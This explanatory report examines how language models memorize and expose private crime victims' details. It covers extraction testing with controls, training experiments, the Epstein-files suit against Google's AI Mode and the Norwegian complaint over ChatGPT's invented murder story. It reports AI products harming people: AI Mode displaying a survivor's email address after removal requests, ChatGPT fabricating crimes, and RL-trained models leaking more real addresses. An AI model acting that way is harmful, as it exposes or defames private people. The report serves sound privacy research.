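Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, argue that an exact copy of training text does not prove memorization without a comparison to the model's output on text it never saw. Models can correctly complete a great deal of unfamiliar text because much of what people write is predictable. The researchers gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training corpus, the openings of Wikipedia passages. It produced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of the passages in its corpus and 1.8% of similar passages written too late to be included. About a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore prediction rather than memorization.

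This is a particular problem for victims, whose details are short. A name, a relationship and a year fit easily into ten tokens. The remedy is to score the suspect sentence against similar sentences that cannot have been in the corpus, which the researchers call controls:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

N is the number of controls, and the score is based on the probability that the model gives to the text. For Anna Lind, a tester could collect 99 sentences about the relatives of murder victims from reports published after the model's training ended. If the sentence about her scores higher than all of them, p is 1/100, and the tester can claim memorization with at most a 1% risk of a false alarm. With fewer than 99 controls, p could not be that low. The guarantee applies to each sentence separately, so somebody who tested 100 sentences about her should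 expect about one false alarm. It also depends on the controls being a fair match, and the comparison can mislead if the other reports are written in a different style or contain more unusual names.

An outsider can do this with an open-weight model. Commercial chatbots often do not reveal the probabilities, as Staufer and Morehouse found with GPT-5 and Grok 3, so people testing the products they use have to rely on the answers.

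### Why a failed test shows little

If the sentence about Anna Lind does not score higher than the controls, the tester can make no claim either way. Cooper and colleagues state that such a result is not evidence against memorization, because another prompt or scoring method might have brought the text out. Their method limits how often a tester wrongly claims memorization, but not how often a tester misses it.

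The GPT-2 study shows how much a prompt can change the result. Given the first digits of pi, GPT-2 continued correctly to 25 digits. When the researchers put "pi is" in front of the same digits, it got 799 right. Prompts also mattered for memorized passages. GPT-2 had produced 273 of them after a prompt of a few words from the web, but it reliably reproduced none when given the same few words again. It reproduced nearly all of them when given everything that had preceded the passage in its earlier output. A widow who types her name into a chatbot is using a very short prompt, so the reply may not reveal what the model has memorized.

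In the WikiMem tests, however, adding other true facts about the person lowered the memorization rate in every model. Staufer suspects that the extra facts make more continuations plausible, which lowers the probability of the right one. It is therefore hard to design a single question that would show whether a model has memorized details about Anna Lind, and a thorough tester would have to try many, with and without the surrounding story.

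A model is less likely to return a victim's details when its training data mentions the victim only a few times, and WikiMem and the GPT-4o results both fit that. But neither rules it out for a given person. Carlini and colleagues extracted text that appeared in only one document, and they did so from whatever GPT-2 happened to produce. They call their total of 604 memorized examples an extremely loose lower bound because they inspected only 1,800 samples, and Carlini has objected to people citing it as the full amount that a model memorizes.

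A model can also have memorized a passage that it will almost never output. For 50-token passages from books, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B needed to give the true text a probability of only 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹ to beat the matched controls. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would count as memorized, but a user would have to ask about 10²⁰ times to get it once. The researchers therefore use "extractable" only for memorized text that a model will almost certainly produce within a realistic number of attempts. If Anna Lind asks a chatbot about herself in 50 different ways and gets nothing, other users who ask similar questions will probably get nothing either. But she still doesn't know whether her street is stored in the weights, which she would need to know before asking a company to remove it.

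## Training experiments: what makes a person's details stick

It is hard to tell why a model memorized one passage from the web and not another, because widely copied text is often also short or simple. To separate these factors, researchers plant chosen text in a training corpus a known number of times, train a model on it, and test what the model can reproduce.

### Repetition

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text in which they had planted book passages, test questions and short biographies. They inserted each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random. Before planting the texts, they deleted any web documents that already matched one, so that the counts would be accurate.

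Many of the biographies were invented. Others were the opening sentences of real European Court of Human Rights cases, which describe the person who brought the case. These applicants are the closest this research comes to private victims, because most are ordinary people who appear in a public document over something they say a state did to them.

The larger model trained on the smaller corpus almost always gave the next detail of a biography correctly when the prompt contained the preceding text and the biography had appeared 16 times in the training data. This held for both the court cases and the invented people. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only an invented person's name. Details late in a biography were generally harder to extract with a short prompt, and a model could memorize one fact from a biography but not another. Someone who has already read about a crime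 is therefore better placed to extract the missing details than someone who has only a name.

The researchers also tried membership inference on the invented biographies. The table gives the chance that a simple test, based on how well the model predicts a text, scores a planted biography above one left out of the training data. Random guessing would give a value of 0.5. Both models trained on 500 billion tokens.

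| Copies in the corpus | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Memorization also depends on the size of the corpus. When the same planted texts were mixed into five times as much web text, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies on nearly every task. Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how frequent a text is relative to the whole corpus. If that held exactly, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would be equivalent to 2,400 copies in the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3, and hardly any private victim has that much coverage. But the largest commercial models also have far more weights than the Hubble models, and the larger Hubble model memorized texts from fewer copies than the smaller one did. Nobody has planted texts this way at commercial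 scale, so it is unclear whether the larger corpus or the larger model has the stronger effect.

Memorization also depends on when the texts appear in training. In another set of models, the researchers planted the texts during only part of the training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the final model did not memorize them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model that had trained on them throughout. Wei and colleagues therefore suggest putting sensitive data early in training. That would do little for a victim whose story also appears in later data, for instance in a newspaper article marking the anniversary of the crime.

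### Varied wording

Repetition can teach a model to recite a sentence about a person without enabling it to answer questions about them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained a model with 124 million weights only on six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then trained it further on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half. With one biography per person, the model could continue the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five versions of each biography, worded differently and with the sentences in a different order, it answered 96.6% correctly.

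Rewording the biographies without shuffling the sentences raised the score to only 41%, while shuffling the same six sentences into five different orders raised it to 70%.

The order of the facts matters because the model predicts each word from the words before it. If every biography gives a birthday, then a birthplace, a university and an employer, the model can predict the employer from the earlier facts without linking it to the person's name. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by training a simple classifier to predict the employer from the model's internal state at different points in the text. With one fixed biography per person, the classifier was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer, where it reached 100%. With five shuffled versions, it was nearly always right before the text had given any of the facts, so the model had linked the employer to the name.

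The model went through the whole set hundreds of times, so it saw even a single biography hundreds of times. The experiment therefore tests what kind of text makes a fact retrievable, and gives little evidence of how much text is needed.

Varied coverage of some people, whom Allen-Zhu and Li call celebrities, also made facts about other people easier to extract, even when they had only one biography each. If the same happens with web text, the large amount of writing about famous people may help a model answer questions about people who are rarely written about.

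In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught one model a set of invented capitals as plain statements, and taught another the same capitals both as statements and in other formats, such as questions and dialogues. They then taught both models new capitals, only as plain statements. When asked for the new capitals in a list format that neither had trained on, the first model was right 0.0% of the time and the second 97.7%. Most of the benefit remained even when the answers in the first stage were wrong. So practice on unrelated facts can also make a fact about a person retrievable, even without varied wording about that person. The skill did not transfer to every format, though, and accuracy on prompts like "X's capital is" rose only from 4% to 17%.

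Varied wording also seems to make facts last longer. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a model 20 invented facts one after another. By the end, the model answered 36.8% of questions about the first 19 facts if they had used varied examples, and 2.9% if they had repeated one statement. But in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), paraphrasing helped only in models with at least 7 billion weights. Its advantage for learning facts shrank as the model processed more other text at each step, and eventually reversed.

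Wei and colleagues also tested wording by training models on reworded versions of the invented biographies instead of exact copies. When a tester knew everything but one fact and had the 8-billion-weight model choose among possible answers, rewording lowered accuracy from 100% to 89%. When the tester knew only the name, the model trained on reworded versions did better than the one trained on exact copies, at least for biographies with many copies. The 1-billion-weight model could not produce the facts in its own words after training on reworded versions. The name-only result is more worrying for a victim, because a curious neighbour or employer is likely to type a name.

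### Fifteen articles and one thread

News coverage of a crime varies in much the same ways as Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. One article about the Lind murder might open with the verdict and mention the widow near the end, another might open with her testimony, and a third, about the change in police practice, might mention her only once. The order of the facts changes and reporters repeat the names, both of which helped in the biography experiments. Because no fixed phrase always comes before the fact that Anna Lind is a widow, a model has to link that fact to her name or her husband's to predict it reliably, and this link allows it to answer questions about her.

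If the 15 articles are lightly edited versions of one agency report, the model is more likely to memorize the wording, and small edits do little to prevent this. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a test with planted passages, scored as in the table above. Ten exact copies of a passage scored 0.90, and ten copies with four tokens changed scored 0.87. Ten copies with about a third of the tokens changed scored 0.68, and a single copy scored 0.59.

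The most useful curve showing how recall changes with the number of exposures comes from *What the Loss Curve Misses* (Lu and Zhang, 2026). Lu and Zhang mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into a billion tokens of educational web text and varied how often each person appeared, from once to 256 times. Each appearance used new combinations of sentences in a new order, so it was more like a new article than a reprint. The model rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Between about 10 and 100 appearances, its recall rose from 20% to 80%.

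On this curve, a fact that appears in all 15 articles, such as the year of the murder, would be near the bottom of the steep part. If recall rises by the same amount each time the count doubles, the model would recall the year about 30% of the time. It would be very unlikely to recall the street, which appears once. This comparison is more reliable than the numbers, because Lu and Zhang's models had only about 40 million weights and a tiny corpus, while a commercial developer uses vastly more of both. The model also needed about 1.5 times as many appearances to learn the same facts when the hardware calculated in a compact 4-bit number format, although the standard measure of training quality was only 2% worse.

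Copies from repeated crawls would raise these counts. If the corpus kept each article and the thread from eight crawls, the model would be trained on 120 copies of articles and eight copies of the thread. That would put the facts in the articles beyond the steep part of Lu and Zhang's curve, though exact copies probably teach facts less well than the varied biographies Lu and Zhang used. The street would still be in the range where the model rarely learned facts.

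So a model is much more likely to reveal that Anna Lind is a widow than to reveal her street, although she would have a better case for having the street removed. This could still change, because what a model reveals about her also depends on its other training data.

### Other people's data

In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) studied how one person's data affects the exposure of another's. They mainly used GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and trained it further on Wikipedia text in which they had inserted real email addresses, each exactly once. The addresses came from the public internal emails of Enron, a collapsed American energy company. To extract the addresses, the researchers prompted the model with 25,000 short snippets of web text and searched its continuations for them.

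Some addresses that researchers could not extract soon after a model had trained on them became extractable after it trained on other text. The researchers call this assisted memorization, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorized addresses. The cause was usually later text that overlapped with the address, such as a shared first name. They found 177 such addresses, and when they removed the overlapping text and repeated that stretch of training, they could extract only 10 of them. A test that finds nothing about a person can therefore go out of date when the developer trains the model on text about someone with a similar name.

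Next, the researchers trained ten versions of the model, adding another tenth of the addresses each time. They extracted 57 addresses from the version trained on half of them and 283 from the version trained on all of them. Some increase was inevitable because there were more addresses to find, but the addresses that had been in the data all along also became easier to extract in 41 of 45 comparisons. In the most extreme case, which was not typical, adding other people's addresses increased memorization by about 7.5 times. Borkar and colleagues left that number out of the abstract when they published the paper at a conference in July 2025. The number of extracted addresses also rose less steeply when the model always chose its most likely next token instead of sampling among several.

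Removing addresses from the training data also exposed those of other people. The researchers deleted every address they had extracted, trained a new model on the remaining data and ran the same 25,000 prompts again. The new model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others that the first model had not. They repeated this cycle until the fourth new model produced no new addresses. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses exposed new ones too. To rule out chance, the researchers trained five new models on the original data, and these revealed fewer new addresses than the models trained after a deletion.

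Borkar and colleagues suggest that the newly exposed addresses had been close to extractable from the start. The original model already predicted them better than it predicted addresses that no model ever produced. Once the most strongly memorized addresses were gone, the next ones became extractable.

Deleting one person's details can expose another's, which is a problem for a legal system that handles erasure one person at a time. Suppose Anna Lind persuades a developer to delete the forum thread and retrain the model, which is the most thorough kind of unlearning. The new model may no longer output her street, but it may now output another widow's address. That woman made no request because the old model never revealed anything about her, and nobody would tell her that the new one does. Handling requests in batches would not solve this, since deleting a random tenth of the addresses had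 the same effect.

A developer could repeat the researchers' cycle of testing, deleting and retraining until nothing new appeared. This would be very expensive for a large model, and the result would apply only to the prompts tested. Masking every street address before training would be cheaper and would not depend on who complained, but it would not hide that a woman is a murder victim's widow.

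The experiment covered only email addresses, which look very similar to one another and often contain names. Street addresses are also somewhat alike, so the effect may well apply to Anna Lind's street. Accounts of a killing have much less in common, and nobody has tested whether deleting one makes another easier to extract. The researchers also did not test approximate unlearning, which developers are more likely to use.

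### Training for better answers

After a model's initial training, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) used it to train three existing models on 1,052 ordinary factual questions with answers from Wikipedia, none of which contained an email address. Before and after this training, they asked each model for the email addresses of 200 real Enron employees and counted an address as recalled if it appeared in any of several attempts. They excluded addresses that could be guessed from the name, such as a first name and surname joined by a dot.

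| Model | Weights | Recalled before | Recalled after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 5.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 15.5% | 37.0% |

The models also listed more real addresses when the researchers asked for a list without naming anyone. DeepSeek's count rose from 50 to 83. The increase did not come simply from more guessing, since the share of real addresses in DeepSeek's lists stayed at about 82%. The researchers had also made up 100 employees with plausible addresses, and in the run they tracked in detail, the model never produced any of these. DeepSeek refused no less often than before, and the other two models refused only slightly less often.

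The training probably made the models better at recalling addresses that their weights already held. This fits the finding by Calderon and colleagues that models fail to recall many facts that they can supply in the original context. The "after" figures come from the point in training where each model recalled the most, so an ordinary training run might have a smaller effect. The study also covered only one kind of personal detail, from a famous collection of emails. But it used real models of up to 671 billion weights and data that nobody had planted, so it is closer to commercial practice than the other experiments.

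A developer might test a model for Anna Lind's street, find nothing and tell her so. If it then trained the same model to answer factual questions better, her street could become easier to extract, even with no new information about her in the training data. The usual checks before a release might not reveal this, because the model would refuse about as often and do about as well on general knowledge tests as before.

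## Complaints and lawsuits over deployed products

Legal complaints describe what people saw when they used a finished product. They often include details that a laboratory test can't, such as what a person asked the company to do and whether it did so. But lawyers choose the facts that help their client, so most of what follows is allegation.

### Three million pages

Jeffrey Epstein, an American financier and convicted sex offender, died in custody in August 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. In November 2025 Congress ordered the Justice Department to publish its unclassified files on him, except for details that would identify victims. The department released more than three million pages between 19 December 2025 and 30 January 2026. Some pages showed survivors' names, phone numbers, email addresses, home cities, occupations or photographs. A survivor who had never spoken publicly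 was a private victim in the strictest sense, because strangers knew about her only from the files.

The department had conducted a review. All Rise News' *Tonight in Your Rights* reports that prosecutors had attributed the late release to a manual check by more than 500 attorneys. The department later blamed human errors, technical errors and the limits of its document software.

Erickson Kramer Osborne's *Class Action Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Damages* (2026), which the law firm filed on 26 March for a Californian survivor known as Jane Doe 1, gives a less forgiving account of the redactions. According to the lawyers, some black boxes only covered the words on the screen, so a reader could copy the passage into a text editor and read it. Some files still had the original text in their metadata. Different documents hid different parts of the same details, so a reader could piece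 them together. Nobody checked whole batches of documents in foreign languages or in formats the software couldn't open.

The loose black boxes matter especially when software extracts text from a PDF, because it usually takes the text layer and ignores whatever is drawn on top. A crawler could therefore collect a name that a person looking at the page would never see.

The Justice Department said that 0.1% of the pages, or about 3,000 of 3 million, exposed victims. But on 5 February it told a federal judge in New York that it had withdrawn at least 9,500 documents, each at least one page long. Both figures could be right if the department withdrew many documents as a precaution, or if it counted the pages before it had finished looking. The lawyers put the number of people affected at about 100. Even a single page can expose a victim's name and phone number.

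The department removed the documents from its own website, but by then other sites had copies. The lawyers allege that the government did nothing to get those copies removed.

### A name and an email link

Google's AI Mode is a search product that splits a question into smaller ones, runs many searches at once and writes a single answer from the results. The lawyers quote its answer to a user who asked whether Jane Doe 1's name appears in the released files. AI Mode confirmed that it does and described her as the sender of several of the published emails. It also printed her full email address as a link, so readers could write to her with one click. The lawyers say they got this answer repeatedly, on several devices.

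Google had known about the problem for weeks, because Jane Doe 1 and her lawyers had written to it several times in February and March with the addresses of the pages concerned. They allege that the content was still there when they sued. Bloomberg Government's *Epstein Survivor Sues US, Google Over Release of Personal Data* reports that neither Google nor the Justice Department immediately commented on the suit.

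The company's conduct after notice is the most useful part of the evidence. If the dates are accurate, a court can compare a removal request with an answer that AI Mode produced later, without knowing anything about language models. Extraction tests, which measure what a system can produce, can't show how a company responds when a victim asks it to stop.

The complaint also describes strangers who phoned and emailed survivors, threatened them and accused them of conspiring with Epstein. It is unclear how much of this AI Mode caused. The lawyers say the same details were in Google's ordinary search results, and AI Mode's answer mentioned searchable databases that already held the files. The question they quote also contained Jane Doe 1's name, so the answer did not reveal her identity to somebody who had never heard of her. But anyone who knew her, such as an employer or a neighbour, could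 learn from it that she was in the files, and a hostile stranger could use it to contact her. The lawyers also warn that AI Mode could name survivors in reply to general questions about Epstein, but they don't quote an example.

The lawyers report that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, another AI search product, gave no information about victims in similar repeated tests. This helps their case because it suggests that Google could have done the same. But the tests are thin evidence about the other products, because the lawyers don't report how many questions they asked or how many survivors they asked about. A product may also have given no information because its search missed the page, a filter removed the name, or the model declined to answer.

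The complaint also doesn't show how often AI Mode exposes victims, since it quotes only one answer about one woman. To estimate a rate, someone would have to ask the same question about all of the roughly 100 survivors, and about a similar number of women who are not in the files, to see whether AI Mode sometimes answers "yes" about them too. Google could do this easily if it had the names, but survivors may not want to share them.

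Almost all the evidence suggests that the answer came from retrieval. AI Mode works by searching, and it attributed the answer to the released documents. The oldest files had been public for about three months when Jane Doe 1 sued, so they were probably too recent to have been used to train the model that generated the answer.

Unlearning would not have helped her, because AI Mode would have run the same searches and found the same pages. Her lawyers say Google could instead leave particular pages out of its index, filter survivors' contact details out of its answers, or change its ranking so that general questions about Epstein don't bring up victims. Filtering contact details is probably the easiest of these to build, at least for email addresses.

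Unlearning could matter later if copies of the files stay online, crawlers collect them, and developers train future models on them. An injunction limited to what Google displays today would not address that. These survivors may also be at greater risk than Anna Lind, because the planting experiments found that repetition makes details easier to extract. People have copied the Epstein files onto many sites, while her street appears in one thread.

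### The case in court

The claim against the government rests on the Privacy Act of 1974, which generally bars federal agencies from disclosing their records about a person without that person's written consent. A victim can get damages, of at least $1,000, only if the agency acted intentionally or willfully. The lawyers argue that the department knew its review would miss things and published anyway because it put speed and volume first. They also suggest, with little direct evidence, that officials wanted to punish the survivors who had campaigned for the release.

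Google faces claims under California law, including unfair business practices, negligence and public disclosure of private facts. To win the private facts claim, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant made private information public, that a reasonable person would find this highly offensive, and that the information is not of legitimate public concern, which is a version of the newsworthiness test. The lawyers suing Google concede that the public may be interested in the Epstein case but argue that it has no legitimate interest in who the survivors are or how to contact them.

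Google's liability may depend largely on whose words the answer contains. Section 230, an American law from 1996, largely protects online services from liability for what other people post, and search engines have long relied on it for the links they show. Jane Doe 1's lawyers argue that AI Mode is not a neutral index and that its answers are Google's own content, probably with this protection in mind. The argument seems fairly strong for the sentences that AI Mode composed about her. It is weaker for the email address, which came from the files unchanged, although Google's product turned it into a link beside her name.

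*Jane Doe 1 v. United States of America*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's public record of the case, shows that four more survivors joined the suit on 8 June and that the plaintiffs added xAI as a defendant. The plaintiffs allege that Google and xAI kept displaying survivors' details after the department had removed or redacted them on its own site and survivors had asked the companies to stop. The plaintiffs in the August class action against xAI make a different allegation, that the company trained Grok on images of a survivor's abuse.

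All three defendants asked the court to dismiss the case in August. According to Law360's *DOJ Says Revealing Epstein Survivor IDs Wasn't Intentional*, the argument is that the disclosure wasn't willful. If the court accepted this, the Privacy Act claim would fail. The argument would help Google and xAI much less, because the Californian claims against them don't depend on whether the government meant to expose anyone. Their joint motion presumably had other grounds.

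On 28 September the judge ruled on discovery, the stage at which each side has to hand over evidence. She let Google and xAI postpone it because she could decide their motion from the complaint alone. She refused the government's request to do the same because its motion depended more on facts, and it alone held some of the relevant information. That is reasonable procedure, but it delays the evidence that would be most informative about the AI products. Google does not yet have to produce records that might show which pages AI Mode drew on, how many other survivors it named and what happened to the removal requests.

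The plaintiffs filed a second amended complaint on 13 November. Because it replaced the version that Google and xAI had challenged, the judge denied the companies' motion as moot and left them free to file another. IBTimes UK's *Judge Allows Epstein Survivors' Privacy Lawsuit to Proceed* (2026) reported on 26 November that a federal judge had allowed the Privacy Act claim against the Justice Department to go forward. The survivors can now try to prove that claim, but the ruling does not settle whether the department acted willfully or whether a company is liable for what its AI product does with the files. The hearing on whether the plaintiffs can represent all the survivors is scheduled for September 2027.

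Anna Lind would have a harder time with a suit like this. Newspapers named her in reports of a public trial that changed police practice, so a company could argue that her connection to the murder was not private and was of public interest. That argument would be weaker for her street, which is much more like Jane Doe 1's email address. Anyone in her position who finds their street in a chatbot's answer could strengthen their case by sending the company a dated request that lists the exact pages, because much of the case against Google depends on what it did once it knew.

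She would also have to think about publicity, because a lawsuit over 15 old articles could easily lead to new ones unless the court protected her identity. Jane Doe 1 and the others sue under pseudonyms with the court's permission, and the parties agreed on a further order about the identities of the other class members.

### A murder that never happened

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian private citizen whom nobody has ever accused of a crime. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to murder the third and was serving Norway's maximum sentence of 21 years. The Vienna privacy organisation noyb quotes the answer in full in its *Complaint* (2025), which it sent to Norway's data protection authority on 20 March that year.

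ChatGPT's story also correctly gave his hometown and said that he had three sons. The age gap between two of the sons in the story was close to a real one.

Holmen isn't a private crime victim, because there was no crime. But if someone else had murdered his sons, he would be one, and an error of this kind would have named a bereaved father as the killer. Unlike GPT-2's false murder story, ChatGPT's wasn't based on real crimes.

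noyb doesn't explain where the true details came from. The model may have memorized a page about the family, or Holmen may have mentioned them in an earlier conversation. It may also have guessed. A Norwegian name suggests a Norwegian city, and his is one of the largest. Three sons is a less obvious guess, but a very large number of people ask chatbots about themselves. Suppose a million of them received an invented family, and one invention in a thousand happened to match. A thousand people would then see a disturbingly accurate story about themselves, and they are the ones most likely to call a lawyer. A single complaint therefore can't show that a model memorized anything, however striking the match, and it can't show how common such answers are.

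The Decoder, a technology news site, tried to get the same answer from ChatGPT and failed. This is little reason to doubt Holmen, since a chatbot's answers vary between attempts and noyb's complaint cites a permanent link to the conversation. But it suggests that a neighbour who looked him up would probably not have seen the same story. noyb also acknowledges that OpenAI has since released a model that searches the web, which may make a repeat less likely. The original answer therefore probably came from the model's weights without any search. A search might have prevented the false statement, whereas in the AI Mode case a search found true information and the product repeated it.

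When Holmen complained to OpenAI, he received what noyb calls a template answer. noyb then turned to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that Norway also applies. It requires organisations to keep the personal data they process accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay. OpenAI tells its users that ChatGPT's output may not accurately reflect real people, and noyb treats this as an admission that the company cannot comply. OpenAI could fairly reply that the law requires only reasonable steps. The authority would then have to decide what is reasonable for a system that can produce a new error each time someone asks, which is harder than deciding whether a database entry is wrong.

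An American in Holmen's position would more likely sue for defamation. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July to win dismissal of a suit over its AI's false statements. But defamation normally requires that the false statement reach someone other than the person it is about, and Holmen got the answer himself. noyb refers only to the harm that would follow if the story got out in his town. The European accuracy rule suits him better because it doesn't require that anyone else see the statement.

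noyb asked the authority for three things. It wanted an order that OpenAI delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model, which means training it further, until it produces accurate results about Holmen. It asked for a temporary limit on OpenAI's processing of his data while the investigation ran, and it suggested a fine. The complaint also spends several pages on whether Norway may decide the case at all, since European rules can send a complaint to the country where a company has its main European office. For OpenAI that could be Ireland. noyb argues that the Dublin office mostly does sales and makes no decisions about the model, and it directed the complaint only at the American company.

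The demand for fine-tuning shows that unlearning is poorly suited to this kind of error. An engineer who wanted to unlearn the story would have no forget set, because no document in the training corpus says that Holmen killed anyone. Holmen could ask for the removal of any pages that mention his real family, but the model might then invent another story with fewer true details.

Removing his name more thoroughly might work better. Anthropic found that Claude declines to answer by default unless it recognises a name, so a model that no longer recognised his might also decline, though ChatGPT may not work the same way. Fine-tuning ChatGPT to give accurate answers would mean teaching it facts about a man who wanted to stay out of public view, unless it were trained to answer that it has no information about him. For most private people that is the better answer, and a victim would probably prefer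 it. It would also be much easier to check than a full biography.

The old conversation still exists, noyb points out. Changing the model does not affect text it has already produced, which users may have saved or shared.

### Blocking a name

A company that can't reliably correct what its model writes about a person can block the product from writing the person's name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names. One was David Mayer, a name that many people share. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged it by mistake, and soon unblocked it. Other names stayed blocked for longer, including that of an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had described as guilty in a bribery scandal he had helped expose. Another was that of an American law professor about whom it had invented a sexual harassment allegation.

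These blocks are output filters, and they prevented true statements as well as false ones. A user could no longer get ChatGPT to discuss the professor's published work or the mayor's time in office. A teacher with a pupil named David Mayer could not get help with a list of pupils. Users also found that including one of the names on a web page could interrupt ChatGPT while it was reading the page.

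A block of this kind would have been a reasonable emergency measure for Holmen. His full name is rare, so the block would affect few other people, and he has no public career that users need to ask about. Anna Lind's name is much more common in Scandinavia, and blocking it would affect many women who have nothing to do with the murder. A narrower filter could block the name only when it appears with the crime, but it would need a model to classify the context, and that model would sometimes make mistakes.

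An abrupt error also draws attention to the missing information. If ChatGPT explained the change in Swedish police practice and then stopped with an error at the widow's name, a curious user would know there was something to look for, and an ordinary search engine would find it in seconds. A plain "I don't have information about her" would attract less attention.

The problem would be worse for the Epstein survivors. If Google blocked every answer that connected one of about 100 names to the files, someone who suspected a particular woman could ask AI Mode about her and about several women who are certainly not in the files. If it refused only the question about her, the refusal would identify her as a survivor. Google would also need to keep a list of the women's names to run the filter, and that list would be as sensitive as the pages the department withdrew. Removing every private email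 address and phone number from answers about the files, whoever they belong to, would require no list, and nobody could use it to check whether a particular woman is a survivor.

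## Erasure requests: delisting records and the law on trained models

Jane Doe 1 wrote to Google several times before she sued. European Union law would have required Google to answer her within a month, or within three in complicated cases. Since 2014, people in the EU have been able to ask search engines to stop listing a page in results for their name. Google's published figures on its decisions are the largest record of how a company weighs a private person's request against the public's interest in old news. The same law applies to companies that train language models, although regulators disagree about whether it covers the models themselves.

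### The record since 2014

The right to have search results delisted began with a Spanish man who found that a search for his name led to a 1998 newspaper announcement of a property auction over debts he had long since settled. On 13 May 2014, in *Google Spain*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a person in his position could make Google drop such a page from results for his name, even if the newspaper lawfully kept it online. The court reasoned that a search engine, unlike the newspaper, gives anyone who types a name a profile of that person. Fortune (2018) called this a right to be delisted, which is more accurate than the usual phrase, the right to be forgotten.

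Five months later Google published anonymous examples of its decisions. In one, a woman had asked it to remove a decades-old article about her husband's murder that included her name, and Google removed the page from the results for her name (9to5Google, *Google's updated 'right to be forgotten' stats*). She was from Italy, according to Lemos (2014), *Google Deletes 170K URLs From Search Database Due to EU Privacy Rules*.

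Her case closely resembles Anna Lind's and is the best evidence that a bereaved relative can succeed. But it is one case, and Google chose which cases to publish. Google would also have more reason to keep the articles in Anna Lind's case, because they are newer and the trial they describe changed how the police work.

According to Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, people had sent Google 1,728,375 requests by 16 February 2025, covering about 6.8 million web addresses. Google had delisted 51.3% of the addresses it had decided on, up from 41.8% in October 2014. About 900,000 addresses were still pending a decision or more information. Private individuals sent about nine in ten of the requests that Google has classified since 2016.

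*Polacy chcą usuwać swoje dane z Google. Tylu wniosków jeszcze nie było* (Tokarz, 2026) reported in October that Google had received nearly 250,000 requests from across Europe for more than 700,000 web addresses, about 2% of them Polish. The article gives no period for the European figure, but it probably runs from January, because Rzeczpospolita's *„Efekt Brzoski” działa. Polacy coraz częściej żądają wymazania z Google* (2026) puts Polish requests since the start of the year at just over 16,000 addresses, which is about 2% of 700,000. If so, Europeans sent more requests in under ten months of 2026 than the roughly 177,000 sent in all of 2024, and the total since 2014 has probably passed two million.

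None of these figures shows how often Google approves victims' requests. Google does sort the pages by content, but its *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs* explains that the "crime" category covers convictions, witness testimony and victim status alike. Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues studied Google's first five years of requests in 2019. According to Staufer's summary, Google approved between 48.2% and 96.8% of the URLs in sensitive categories, which included crime and home addresses, and between 3.4% and 34.4% in categories such as politics and professional life. Google probably approves victims' requests more often than those in the crime category as a whole, because it treats a requester's past crime as a reason to keep a page, and that reason doesn't apply to victims.

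Google's published examples include a 2003 news article about a family's living conditions. One relative asked on behalf of everyone it named, and Google delisted it for all of them because it was old and of little public interest. In another case, a social worker asked Google to delist five articles on behalf of a person convicted of raping a relative and two other minors. Google kept four, citing the seriousness of the crimes, and asked for more information about the fifth. Keeping them seems right, but they still come up in searches for the offender's name, and readers who know the family may be able to work out who the relative was. Delisting can do little for that victim, because if the articles leave out the victim's name, a search for it wouldn't normally find them.

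Google also lists the ten websites from which it has delisted the most URLs. Five of them show how much the outcome of a request depends on the kind of site.

| Website | Kind of site | Addresses requested | Delisted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mrkoll.se | Swedish people directory | 77,213 | 57,541 | 75% |
| ratsit.se | Swedish people directory | 30,069 | 22,060 | 73% |
| krimfup.se | Swedish crime records | 19,250 | 16,881 | 88% |
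| groups.google.com | Archive of discussion groups | 38,367 | 20,788 | 54% |
| www.facebook.com | Social network | 119,319 | 50,201 | 42% |

Google Groups hosts old discussions much like the thread that gives Anna Lind's street, and Google delisted just over half of the URLs people reported from that site. A request to delist the thread should have a better chance than that, because Google gives aggregator pages with personal contact or address details as a common example of pages without public interest. Her street is the same kind of information, although it appears in a forum post rather than a directory.

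Four of the ten sites are Swedish, though Sweden has fewer than 11 million people. Sweden has long let websites obtain a publishing certificate that gives them much the same constitutional protection as a newspaper. This probably explains part of the pattern, since people who cannot force a site to delete an entry may turn to Google instead. The protection also means that a stranger may be able to find a Swedish widow's address without the thread or a language model.

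### Searches that still find the page

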